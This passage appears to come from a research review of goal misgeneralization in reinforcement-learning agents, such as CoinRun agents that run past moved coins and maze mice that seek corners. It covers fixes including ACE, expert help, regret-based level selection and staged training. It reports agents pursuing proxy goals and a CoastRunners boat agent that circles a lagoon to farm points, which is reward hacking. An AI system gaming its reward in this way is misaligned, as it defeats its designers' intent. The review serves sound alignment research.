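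Nait El Barj and Sautory had a similar problem with averaging in Maze. They mixed the reward learned from GPT-4 with the original reward in equal parts. When the cheese region was smaller than 4, the agent generalized no better than with the original reward alone. The learned reward penalized running to the corner only rarely and mildly, and the original reward outweighed this penalty.

### Why the 2 percent experiment is not comparable

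The 71.70 percent figure is not directly comparable with the result that rewarded training with the coin moved in 2 percent of levels cut goal misgeneralization to perhaps a third. Armstrong and colleagues counted the levels on which an agent got the coin, whereas Langosco and colleagues counted the levels on which it missed the coin and reached the end.

For example, suppose one agent gets the coin on 70 of 100 levels, dies on 20 and runs past the coin to the end on 10. A second agent also gets the coin on 70 levels, but dies on 5 and runs past the coin to the end on 25. Their coin rates are identical, but the second agent misgeneralizes two and a half times as often. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how often the agents died or got stuck.

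The baselines also differ. Langosco and colleagues measured how often their agents would have hit an invisible coin, while Armstrong and colleagues used a separate program. They mention the discrepancy in a footnote and say that an author of the earlier paper considered their scoring reasonable.

### Whether "solving" is the right word

The ACE agent learned to pursue the coin to some extent. In one published example, the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall, leaving the coin behind, while the ACE agent turns back to get it. An agent never has to go back for a coin on ordinary levels, so this is better evidence of coin-seeking than a higher coin-collection rate alone. In another example, monsters stand near the coin. The standard agent stays on the left, but the ACE agent goes straight to the coin, ending the level before the monsters reach the agent.

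But these are two selected levels, and the agent still failed to get the coin on 28.3 percent of the 50,000. Some moved coins may be hard to reach, but the paper gives no rate for an agent trained with the true reward, so it is unclear how many of these failures were avoidable. It also doesn't report how often the agent died or whether it still completed ordinary levels as well as before, which are both part of the standard for a correction. "Partly correcting" would describe the result better than "solving". The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title and calls generalization in one test environment "a good start".

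The experiment fills a gap left by the work on randomized coins, in which researchers trained new agents from scratch. The ACE agent instead kept learning after its ordinary training, so its result suggests that an agent can change its goal fairly quickly. Some of the old goal may also have survived, as it did in Brown and Young's maze agents. Brown and Young also found that reversing the order of two training stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

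The agent received no reward from the game on the new levels, but the person gave it new information about the reward by choosing the right goal. Choosing between two candidates can take one yes-or-no answer, while choosing among eight would take at least three. The person must also be able to tell the candidates apart. That is easy with a coin and a wall, but an image of a yellow line doesn't show whether a candidate detects the line's red or green color values.

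ACE also needs examples of the new situation before it can help. In *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, Kahn (2023) reports that Armstrong saw good progress with half of the 50 levels and that the company wanted to reduce the number to zero, so that an agent would find the right goal the first time it met something unfamiliar. Failing on the first few levels is harmless in CoinRun, but a self-driving car could injure people if it had to learn from its first encounters with pedestrians in unexpected places.

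### Asking an expert for help

Trinh and colleagues let an agent hand over individual decisions to an expert, without changing the agent's goal. They trained the agent on ordinary levels, where it learned to run right, and trained a second agent, the expert, on levels with moved coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose the action for that step. They tested different rules for when to ask, each on 1,000 levels, and compared how often the agent got the coin for a given share of steps with help.

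Under their simplest rules, the agent asks for help when it seems unsure what to do. For one such rule, the researchers recorded the probability of the agent's most likely action at every step on ordinary levels. On the new levels, the agent asked whenever this probability fell below a chosen percentile of the recorded values. With the 20th percentile, it asked on about 20 percent of steps. Four other measures of uncertainty worked about equally well.

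All five rules beat playing without help, even when the agent asked for help very rarely. But it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, although that was the obvious difference from its training. This makes sense if the agent's policy is simply to run right, since it can keep running past a coin but has nowhere to go when it reaches a wall with no coin.

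The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns what ordinary data looks like and gives unusual data a high score. One version used the frames, and another used the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. The activation version clearly improved on the uncertainty rules, but the frame version barely did, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. With the activation version, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but the researchers found no connection between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

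Asking the expert at random did as well as the detector and significantly better than the uncertainty rules. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the expert can step in before the agent passes the coin. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of asking at each step and the coin is in view for 20 steps, the chance of at least one request in that time is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. One expert action won't always be enough, but it is more useful then than at the wall.

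Asking for help gets the agent more coins without correcting it, because its own policy stays the same. Without the expert, it would run past the coin again. The experiment also still relies on reward on the new levels, because the expert learned from it. In practice, a person who knows the goal could replace the expert.

### Whether the agent represents the coin

To find out how much better the requests could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, a helper chose between the agent's action and the expert's. One helper took the frames as input, and the other took only the agent's activations. Both did far better than the other rules, and both also beat the expert playing alone.

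The helper that saw the frames requested help on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that saw the activations requested help on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin and 13.4 percent without it. It mostly requested help near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether and how far to jump. Many coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so this was a good strategy even for a helper that couldn't detect coins.

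Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't capture the coin's existence, and suggest that PPO leaves out whatever doesn't immediately matter to the reward. Their conclusion is consistent with the finding that the critic in similar agents didn't discernibly distinguish between images with and without a coin.

The evidence is suggestive but indirect. A helper may not use information that is available, especially if it does well without it. The helper requested help less often with a coin present, which could mean that the activations contain some trace of the coin, or only that coins tend to appear in certain surroundings. The second-to-last layer is also close to the output, and earlier layers may detect objects that later layers discard. In Maze, channels halfway through the network tracked the cheese's position even when the mouse went to the corner. A more direct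 test would train a simple classifier on each layer to predict whether a coin is visible, but Trinh and colleagues report no such test.

If they are right, editing is limited, because an activation edit can strengthen a coin signal only if the network has one. Otherwise, the agent would need further training to learn to recognize coins.

### What each method needs

The methods avoid reward on the new levels by getting information from somewhere else.

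| Method | From the new levels | From a person or other judge | From the network's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, averaging | Frames from 50 levels, then practice | Nothing | No use reported |
| ACE, one choice | Frames from 50 levels, then 100,000 steps of practice | One choice between two images | No use reported |
| Asking when unsure | The current frame | An action at every request | Action probabilities or the scores behind them |
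| Asking when activations look unusual | The current frame | An action at every request | Second-to-last layer |
| Asking at random | Nothing | An action at every request | Nothing |
| GPT-4 feedback in Maze | 158 runs | Comparisons of 1,800 pairs of runs | Nothing |

ACE needs the least human judgment, but the agent has to practice on the new levels. Asking for help requires no practice there, but an expert has to be available for as long as the agent plays. GPT-4 replaced the human judge but was not always reliable. It chose the run shown second in 56 percent of pairs, so Nait El Barj and Sautory showed it every pair in both orders. The reward model they trained on its answers identified only about half of the runs GPT-4 had chosen, but when it picked a winner, it matched GPT-4's choice at least 95 percent of the time.

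None of the methods made good use of the network's internals. The best attempt, with the unusual activations, only matched asking at random.

### Later work on asking for help

The group behind the expert experiment then ran a larger one. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including CoinRun. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated rules in several. Uncertainty rules significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun experiment.

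They also trained helpers directly on the test environments. In 15 of the 19, helpers that saw the frames did better than those that had only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The weakness of internal features is therefore not limited to agents with a wrong goal. In this version of CoinRun, the agent trained on easy levels and faced hard ones, and the coin's position was not deliberately changed. The results are therefore better evidence about capability failures than about goal misgeneralization.

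The same limitation affects how Danesh and colleagues choose when an agent should ask for help. They can't consult the real expert before deployment, so they simulate this on training levels, with a less trained agent asking for help and the fully trained agent acting as the expert. This imitates an agent that lacks skill but not one that runs past coins, because on ordinary levels both agents would find the coin at the end.

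In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study where to collect human feedback rather than when to ask for an action. Their algorithm first picks environments that rule out different possible rewards, then requests inexpensive kinds of feedback there. With the same feedback budget, this produced rewards that worked better in unfamiliar environments than spreading the feedback evenly did. In CoinRun, this would mean asking for feedback on levels where the coin has been moved.

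## How many distinguishing levels are needed and how to find them

If the reward is correct on unusual levels, designers can include such levels in training. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 percent of the training levels was enough to change what most agents pursued. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether such a small share of levels also works in other tasks, and whether a program can find the useful levels when they are even rarer.

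### Regret

Their approach depends on regret, which is how much an agent loses on a level by not playing it as well as possible:

regret of an agent on a level = best possible average return on that level − the agent's average return on it

Suppose a mouse could earn 0.98 by going straight to the cheese, but it usually goes to an empty corner and averages 0.10. Its regret on that level is 0.88. Its regret is zero if the cheese is in the corner, or if walls completely surround the cheese, since no agent could then do better.

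Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. The risk of goal misgeneralization is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In ordinary CoinRun, α is essentially 0, and moving the coins at test time brings β close to 1.

### Why a proxy-seeking agent can pass

Ordinary training is meant to maximize an agent's average return over a fixed mix of levels, with returns ranging from 0 to 1. In practice it stops somewhat short of the maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it may produce any agent whose average return is within some margin ε of the best.

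Their first theorem shows that when α is no larger than ε, at least one agent within the margin pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. If a proxy-seeking agent can lose more than C on each distinguishing level, this agent's average return after deployment is more than β × C below the best.

For example, suppose 1 percent of the training levels are distinguishing and training stops once the agent's average return is within 0.02 of the best. A proxy-seeking agent plays the other 99 percent perfectly. Even if it earns nothing on the distinguishing levels, its average falls by at most 0.01, so it meets the stopping condition. If it then meets only distinguishing levels after deployment and loses 0.9 on each, its average falls by 0.9.

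The theorem proves only that training may produce such an agent. An agent with the intended goal would also pass, and the theorem doesn't cover which of the two is easier to learn.

The condition is also stricter than necessary because it assumes that a proxy-seeking agent may earn nothing on distinguishing levels. When the coin moves in 2 percent of CoinRun levels, accidental hits reduce the coin-ignoring agent's average loss to about 0.009, so training must come within 0.009 of the best return to rule it out.

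### Choosing the worst levels

An alternative is to let a second program, the adversary, choose the training levels. It looks for the mix on which the current agent has the most regret, and the agent trains to reduce that regret. This objective is known as minimax expected regret:

minimize over agents [ maximize over mixes of levels ( the agent's average regret ) ]

In the example, the adversary would drop the 99 percent of levels that the proxy-seeking agent plays well and choose only distinguishing ones. The agent's shortfall would rise from at most 0.01 to 0.9, far above the margin of 0.02.

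According to the second theorem, any agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return after deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets there. The proof is short:

1. If an agent can see which level it is playing, it could in principle play every level perfectly. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. An agent within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on the worst possible mix, and so on every other mix.
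3. The levels it meets after deployment are one of those mixes.

Conversely, an agent that stays within ε of the best return on every possible mix must be within ε of the lowest worst-case regret. An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee only by the size of its error. If it can miss the worst mix by 0.05 and the agent's margin is 0.02, the agent is within 0.07 of the best return.

CoinRun doesn't meet the condition in step 1, because its agent sees only its immediate surroundings. If the coin could be out of sight on either of two paths, no agent can choose correctly every time, so some regret is unavoidable. The adversary may then concentrate on levels with high unavoidable regret, leaving little training pressure to correct the agent's smaller mistakes on other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such games and point to a refinement of the objective that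 would address the problem.

When the adversary chose the levels with the lowest scores, it mostly collected levels where no agent could score. In the cheese-corner task, about 80 percent of the collected levels were unsolvable in most settings, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary generated levels. The agents didn't even learn to play ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this because regret is zero when the cheese is unreachable.

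### Three tasks with rare distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three tasks modeled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In each task, a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls.

- **Cheese in the corner.** The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is normally in the top left corner. In distinguishing levels, it can be anywhere.
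- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese normally lies on a dish. In distinguishing levels, the two are in different places, and the game ends if the mouse reaches the dish first.
- **Keys and chests.** The mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time on keys it can't use.

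The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001 to 10 percent, with further runs at 0 and 100 percent. Agents trained for 200 million steps in the cheese tasks and 400 million with keys and chests. In the cheese tasks, plain random training uses roughly 1.6 million new levels, so a share of 0.001 percent means only about 16 distinguishing levels in total.

Plain random training, or domain randomization, uses levels as the generator produces them. The researchers compared it with two ways of selecting levels by regret. Prioritized level replay keeps a collection of about 4,000 levels, adds new ones when the agent's regret on them is high, and trains the agent on the collection. ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used. In the main experiments, the alterations could move walls, for example, but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing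 one, so ACCEL had to find a distinguishing level before it could make more like it.

### The share each method needed

The table gives the approximate results on distinguishing levels.

| Task | Share needed with plain random training | Results of selecting levels by regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 10% | Every version worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% | Worked at lower shares |
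| Keys and chests | 10% | Worked at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain random training |

Agents that did badly on distinguishing levels still played ordinary levels well and were good at reaching the corner or the dish. Their failures were therefore mostly goal misgeneralization rather than capability failures.

The most successful combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which worked in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 0.001 percent. Even a few distinguishing levels can be enough if a program identifies them as useful and makes many variations of them. Selecting by regret took about twice as long as plain random training, mainly because the agent must play extra games to measure its regret.

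Average returns can hide particular failures. For one agent per setting in the cheese-corner task, the researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting place fixed and tried the cheese in 122 positions. With the better methods, agents got the cheese in more of these positions, but some agents still failed in others.

### Why 2 percent is not a general rule

Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the CoinRun result as showing that a 2 percent share of distinguishing levels prevents goal misgeneralization. This somewhat overstates the result, since some misgeneralization remained. But CoinRun needed much less variation than the cheese-corner task, where plain random training failed at 1 percent and needed about 10 percent.

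The number of different levels doesn't explain this, since a 2 percent share was 2,000 levels in CoinRun and a 1 percent share was about 16,000 in the cheese-corner task. A likelier reason is that accidental rewards are more common in CoinRun, whereas a mouse heading for a corner can easily miss the cheese. Another possible reason is that the mouse can see where the corner is, as in the original Maze. Nobody has tested these explanations.

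The threshold can also change within a single task. In the main dish experiments, the network's input represented the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input represented each position once, even plain random training prevented misgeneralization fairly well with a small share of distinguishing levels. Adding more copies of the dish's position made plain random training much more likely to fail, but hardly affected training on levels selected by regret. So the necessary share depends partly on how prominent the proxy is, which designers may not know.

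The share of distinguishing levels needed probably also depends on how much reward the mistake loses. With the usual discount of 0.999 per step, a mouse that spends 40 extra steps on useless keys loses only about 4 percent of the value of the chests it opens later, unless it runs out of time. Such a small loss gives only a weak training signal, which may be why keys and chests needed a large share of distinguishing levels.

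Longer plain random training helped a little. In the dish task, when 0.1 percent of the training levels were distinguishing, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The distinguishing levels also have to be varied enough. In another test, the cheese in these levels could appear only in a square region around the corner, and the agents were then tested with cheese anywhere in the level. Plain random training did badly at every region size, but regret-based selection succeeded in some cases. CoinRun agents did better in a similar test by Shah and colleagues.

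### When the regret estimate is wrong

Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return on each level. This is easy to compute for a small maze, where a program can find the shortest path to the cheese. For keys and chests, the researchers' program compared 21,600 possible orders of collection per level. According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), exact regret is infeasible to calculate in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy, so practical methods approximate it.

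Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this one:

estimated regret = highest return ever achieved on the level − current average return on it

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away, so the best possible return is 0.98. The mouse usually goes to the corner, but in one of ten attempts it wanders into the cheese after 50 steps and earns 0.95. Its average return is about 0.10, so the estimated regret is 0.85, close to the true value of 0.88. If the mouse has never found the cheese, the true regret is 0.98, but the highest return so far is 0 and so is the estimate, which leads the adversary to treat one of the most useful levels as worthless.

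This explains the poor results with keys and chests. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so the mouse rarely opens several of them by luck, and the estimate stays too low. ACCEL made the results worse by producing more of the levels that the estimate wrongly favored. In CoinRun, accidental hits on moved coins should make the estimate more reliable, but the experiments didn't include CoinRun.

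Researchers are working on better estimates, including for programs that generate their own levels (*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, 2026). Another approach favors levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. It doesn't require knowing the best possible return, but it could miss a level that a proxy-seeking agent always fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this approach for goal misgeneralization.

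### What the adversary has to be given

The adversary can calculate regret from the agent's scores, without using the network's internals. It also doesn't need any information about the proxy goal, or even about whether there is one. In CoinRun, it could favor levels with moved coins without anyone specifying that the coin's position matters.

Regret-based selection can only choose among levels that the generator produces or that result from altering existing levels. When the generator produced no distinguishing levels and alterations couldn't move the cheese, there were none to select. ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even with such a generator when its alterations could move the cheese to a random square.

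Designers therefore don't have to guess which variation matters, as long as the program can produce it. For example, someone had to write the operation that moves the cheese. For the agent that learned to reach a yellow line, the program would need to change the line's color and add other yellow objects. The second theorem has the same limit, since its guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can choose from.

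The method also requires a correct reward on the levels the adversary finds. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a case of a flawed reward in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without having to finish the race. An adversary using this score would make the problem worse, because an agent that raced properly would have high regret wherever such a lagoon existed, and training would then push it to circle.

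### When the wrong goal comes first

In all these experiments, the agents could meet distinguishing levels from the start of training. The experiments therefore don't show whether adding varied levels still works when a designer discovers the fault later, once the agent already pursues the wrong goal.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, show that an agent can leave the wrong goal behind during a single training run. They used a simplified cheese-corner task without interior walls, in which the cheese was in a random place in 40 to 70 percent of levels. In a typical run, the mouse went through three stages:

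- At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
- Then it headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there.
- Finally it went straight to the cheese.

The mix of levels stayed the same throughout, and the changes between stages were fairly sudden. If training had stopped during the middle stage, the mouse would have sought the corner. This gives some support to the guess, from the study of a maze agent's direction channels, that the agent had learned to seek the corner first and the cheese later. With some settings, though, the mouse went directly from the first behavior to the last, with no middle stage.

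Elliott and colleagues explain the order by the complexity of each policy. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, is lower when more of the nearby settings of the network's weights perform equally well. It averaged about 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages. For an idealized learner, they derive the amount of experience n at which a more complex policy with less regret replaces a simpler one:

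n / ln n = difference in complexity / difference in average regret

If the difference in complexity is 200 and the corner-seeking policy has 0.1 more regret on average, the switch comes after about 19,800 games. If distinguishing levels are half as common, the difference in regret falls to 0.05 and the switch comes after about 42,600 games. Making these levels rarer therefore lets the simpler, wrong goal persist for longer. The researchers haven't established how closely real training follows this formula, but it is consistent with the behavior of the dish agents that stopped misgeneralizing only after extra training.

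These mice trained on the distinguishing levels from the beginning. To study the effect of later changes in training, Brown and Young trained maze agents in two stages with different goals. Each maze had 8 by 8 squares and contained a goal object in one of three colors and one of four shapes. They trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects for 3 million steps, then trained copies of it on a new object for another 3 million. This gave 108 agents, and they trained 190 more with an extra, unrewarded object in the maze during at least one stage. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 games per pair.

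Agents partly kept their old preferences after the second stage of training, and they formed weaker new ones when both goals shared a feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young's model of these preferences offers an explanation. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape, and training raises these values until the goal object's total reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1.4 and all features are equally easy to learn.

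| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

After training on the red diamond, red is already worth 0.70, so a red cross starts halfway to the target. The remaining 0.70 is split between red and cross. The value of diamonds stays the same because no diamonds appear in the new training. Given a choice between a diamond and a cross of the same color, this agent would choose the diamond, even though its latest training rewarded only the cross. If the training order were reversed, it would choose the cross.

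What an agent had trained on earlier mattered considerably, but the order of the stages usually had little effect. Brown and Young's full model had a prediction error of 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that ignored the order, 0.204 for one that considered only the last stage, and 0.368 for random guessing. Order effects were strong only when the two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young trained just one agent for each sequence, so some of the individual differences may be due to chance.

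The results suggest that a CoinRun agent might keep some attraction to the end of the level after learning to pursue moved coins, but the comparison is loose. In the two-stage experiments where old values persisted, the old goal object was no longer in the maze, so the agent's attraction to it did not reduce its reward. The end of a CoinRun level is still there after the coin moves, and an agent that runs to it without the coin loses reward. Continued training should therefore weaken the old goal more than it did in the maze experiments.

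The retraining experiments with ACE and GPT-4 changed agents' behavior partway through training, but they did not use the game's own reward on the new levels. Neither experiment compared adding varied levels late in training with including them from the start.

A participant in an online forum discussion of possible interpretability projects proposed reproducing a CoinRun agent that runs right, retraining it to pursue the coin, and examining saved copies of the network along the way. This could show whether the agent loses its tendency to run right or keeps it alongside a new attraction to coins, and whether the network has to learn to detect coins or starts using a detector it already has. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest work is by Elliott and colleagues, who followed saved copies of their maze agents from one goal to the next, but measured behavior and overall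 complexity rather than the features responsible for the behavior. They suggest applying their complexity measure to individual layers, which might reveal internal changes before the agent's behavior changes.
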